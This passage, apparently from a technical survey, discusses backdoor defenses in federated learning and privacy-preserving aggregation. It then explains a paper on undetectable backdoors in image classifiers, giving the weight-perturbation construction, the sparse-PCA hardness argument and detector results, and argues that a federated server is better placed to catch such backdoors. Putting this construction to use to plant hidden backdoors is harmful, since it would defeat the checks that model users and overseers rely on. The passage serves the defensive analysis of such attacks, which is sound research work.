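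Federated systems use such protocols because an update can reveal something about the data behind it, so a server that inspects updates for backdoors could also use them to learn about clients. Finer inspection also needs more information. Comparing whole updates from 20 clients takes 190 comparisons, and repeating this for each of ResNet18's 62 weight matrices and bias vectors takes 11,780. Each comparison could leak something unless the server computes it under encryption as well.

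As a compromise, the server can see only sums over small groups of clients, which protects individuals. But in a sum of five updates, honest noise has five times the variance, so a malicious change of a given size is harder to detect. Rejecting a group also discards the updates of its honest members. If the server divides 20 clients at random into four groups of five, and four clients are malicious, each group has a 28% chance of containing no attacker. Even a perfect detector that dropped every contaminated group would lose about 65% of the honest clients on average.

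In another approach, each client splits its update into random pieces and sends them to two servers. Neither server can read the update alone, but together they can compute distances or cosines and reveal only the final decision. This works as long as the servers don't collude. *DSFL* (2025) proposes a two-server framework with group-based secure aggregation. A client can also attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update satisfies some condition without revealing the update. ByzSFL, which *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) cites, combines such proofs with robust aggregation.

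Other 2025 designs that combine privacy with Byzantine robustness include *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* and *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*. Encrypting the inputs to a check doesn't improve the check, so a private version of Krum would still miss a backdoor that ordinary Krum misses. FedSurrogate would be particularly hard to run under encryption, because the servers would have to rank layers, cluster clients, store their scores and exchange layers between models without seeing the underlying data.

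### A backdoor that no efficient test should find

These defenses all assume that a good enough test could tell a malicious update from an honest one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption in a different setting, where someone downloads a finished image classifier from a stranger and inspects its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a backdoor could be undetectable in simple networks with a single layer of random weights, and the 2026 paper extends the idea to ordinary trained networks.

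Their attacker changes only the fully connected layers at the end. For each such layer, the attacker picks a secret direction $s$, and then changes some columns of the weight matrix, each of which controls one output of the layer. A column $w$ becomes

$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s ,$$

where $\eta$ is random Gaussian noise in every coordinate and $\xi$ is a random number. A faint pattern added to an image makes the earlier layers produce a signal along $s$, which the altered columns pass on to the attacker's chosen class. The noise $\eta$ does nothing for the backdoor except hide it.

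The proof compares this model with a *clean reference*, the same network with the noise but without $\xi s$. Choudhary and colleagues show that if the original network classifies most inputs by a clear margin and the noise is small enough, the reference gives the same answers, so a sound detector should pass it. Distinguishing the two models is then a known statistical problem called sparse PCA. After subtracting the original weights and rescaling, the detector has $t$ columns of length $d$ and must decide whether they are pure noise or have extra variance $\theta$ along a hidden direction with only $k$ non-zero entries. Here $\theta$ is the variance of $\xi$ divided by the noise variance in one coordinate.

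Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time if $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\theta$ is much smaller than

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}} .$$

The theorem states that, under this assumption, the advantage of any polynomial-time detector tends to zero as the layers get wider. A detector's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags backdoored and clean reference models. This holds even if the detector knows the attack, the original weights and the training distribution, as long as it doesn't know the secret choices.

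In the experiments, the "sparse" direction has few non-zero entries only after a rotation of the coordinate system. It is dense in the ordinary weights, so a defender who searched for a handful of changed coordinates would not find it.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 93.5% of the time in ResNet18 and 99.6% in a vision transformer. On German traffic signs, it succeeded only 60.8% of the time in ResNet18, and results varied widely between runs. Three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Further training on a small clean dataset cut the backdoor's success rate in ResNet18 to 40% on CIFAR-10 but left it above 99% in the transformer.

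The theorem describes layers that grow without limit, and the tested networks are far from meeting its conditions. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, so the expression above is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report ratios that put $\theta$ between about 9,200 and 25,600 for this network. They argue that what matters is how $\theta$ grows with width, and that $\theta$ doesn't grow faster than $k$ across their networks.

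At these sizes, though, the hidden part of a typical column is at least four times as long as the noise. Anyone who had the original weights could subtract them and find that many columns of the difference were nearly parallel. The drop in accuracy is another clue, since the backdoored ResNet18 scored 78.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images while the clean reference kept the original 86.8%.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to a federated server

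A federated server is in a much better position to detect a backdoor than someone who downloads one model, because it sent out $w_t$ and can always subtract the starting weights, and because it can compare clients with each other. Honest updates are also very different from the proof's clean reference, which is a single model plus independent Gaussian noise. They change every layer, and their entries are correlated because clients learn related tasks. An update built exactly as in the theorem would be zero in all the convolutional layers, and no honest client would send such an update.

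The attacker could fill those layers with an average of clean models, as in layer-wise poisoning, but the proof would then no longer apply. A new proof would have to show that the complete update is indistinguishable from the updates real clients compute on real data, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of those updates.

Repetition also helps the server. Averaging shrinks a malicious change, so an attacker usually has to send it many times. If four clients used the same hidden direction for 100 rounds, the server would have 400 times as many columns to examine. The threshold in the theorem falls with the square root of the number of columns, so it would be 20 times lower. The attacker could avoid this by changing the direction each time, but the changes would then no longer add up to one backdoor.

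Choudhary and colleagues also exclude defenses that act during training, such as clipping updates or replacing layers. Their setting is closer to that of a customer who receives the finished federated model and knows nothing about the clients. Secure aggregation brings the server somewhat closer to that position, but the server still has the starting model and receives a new sum of client updates every round.
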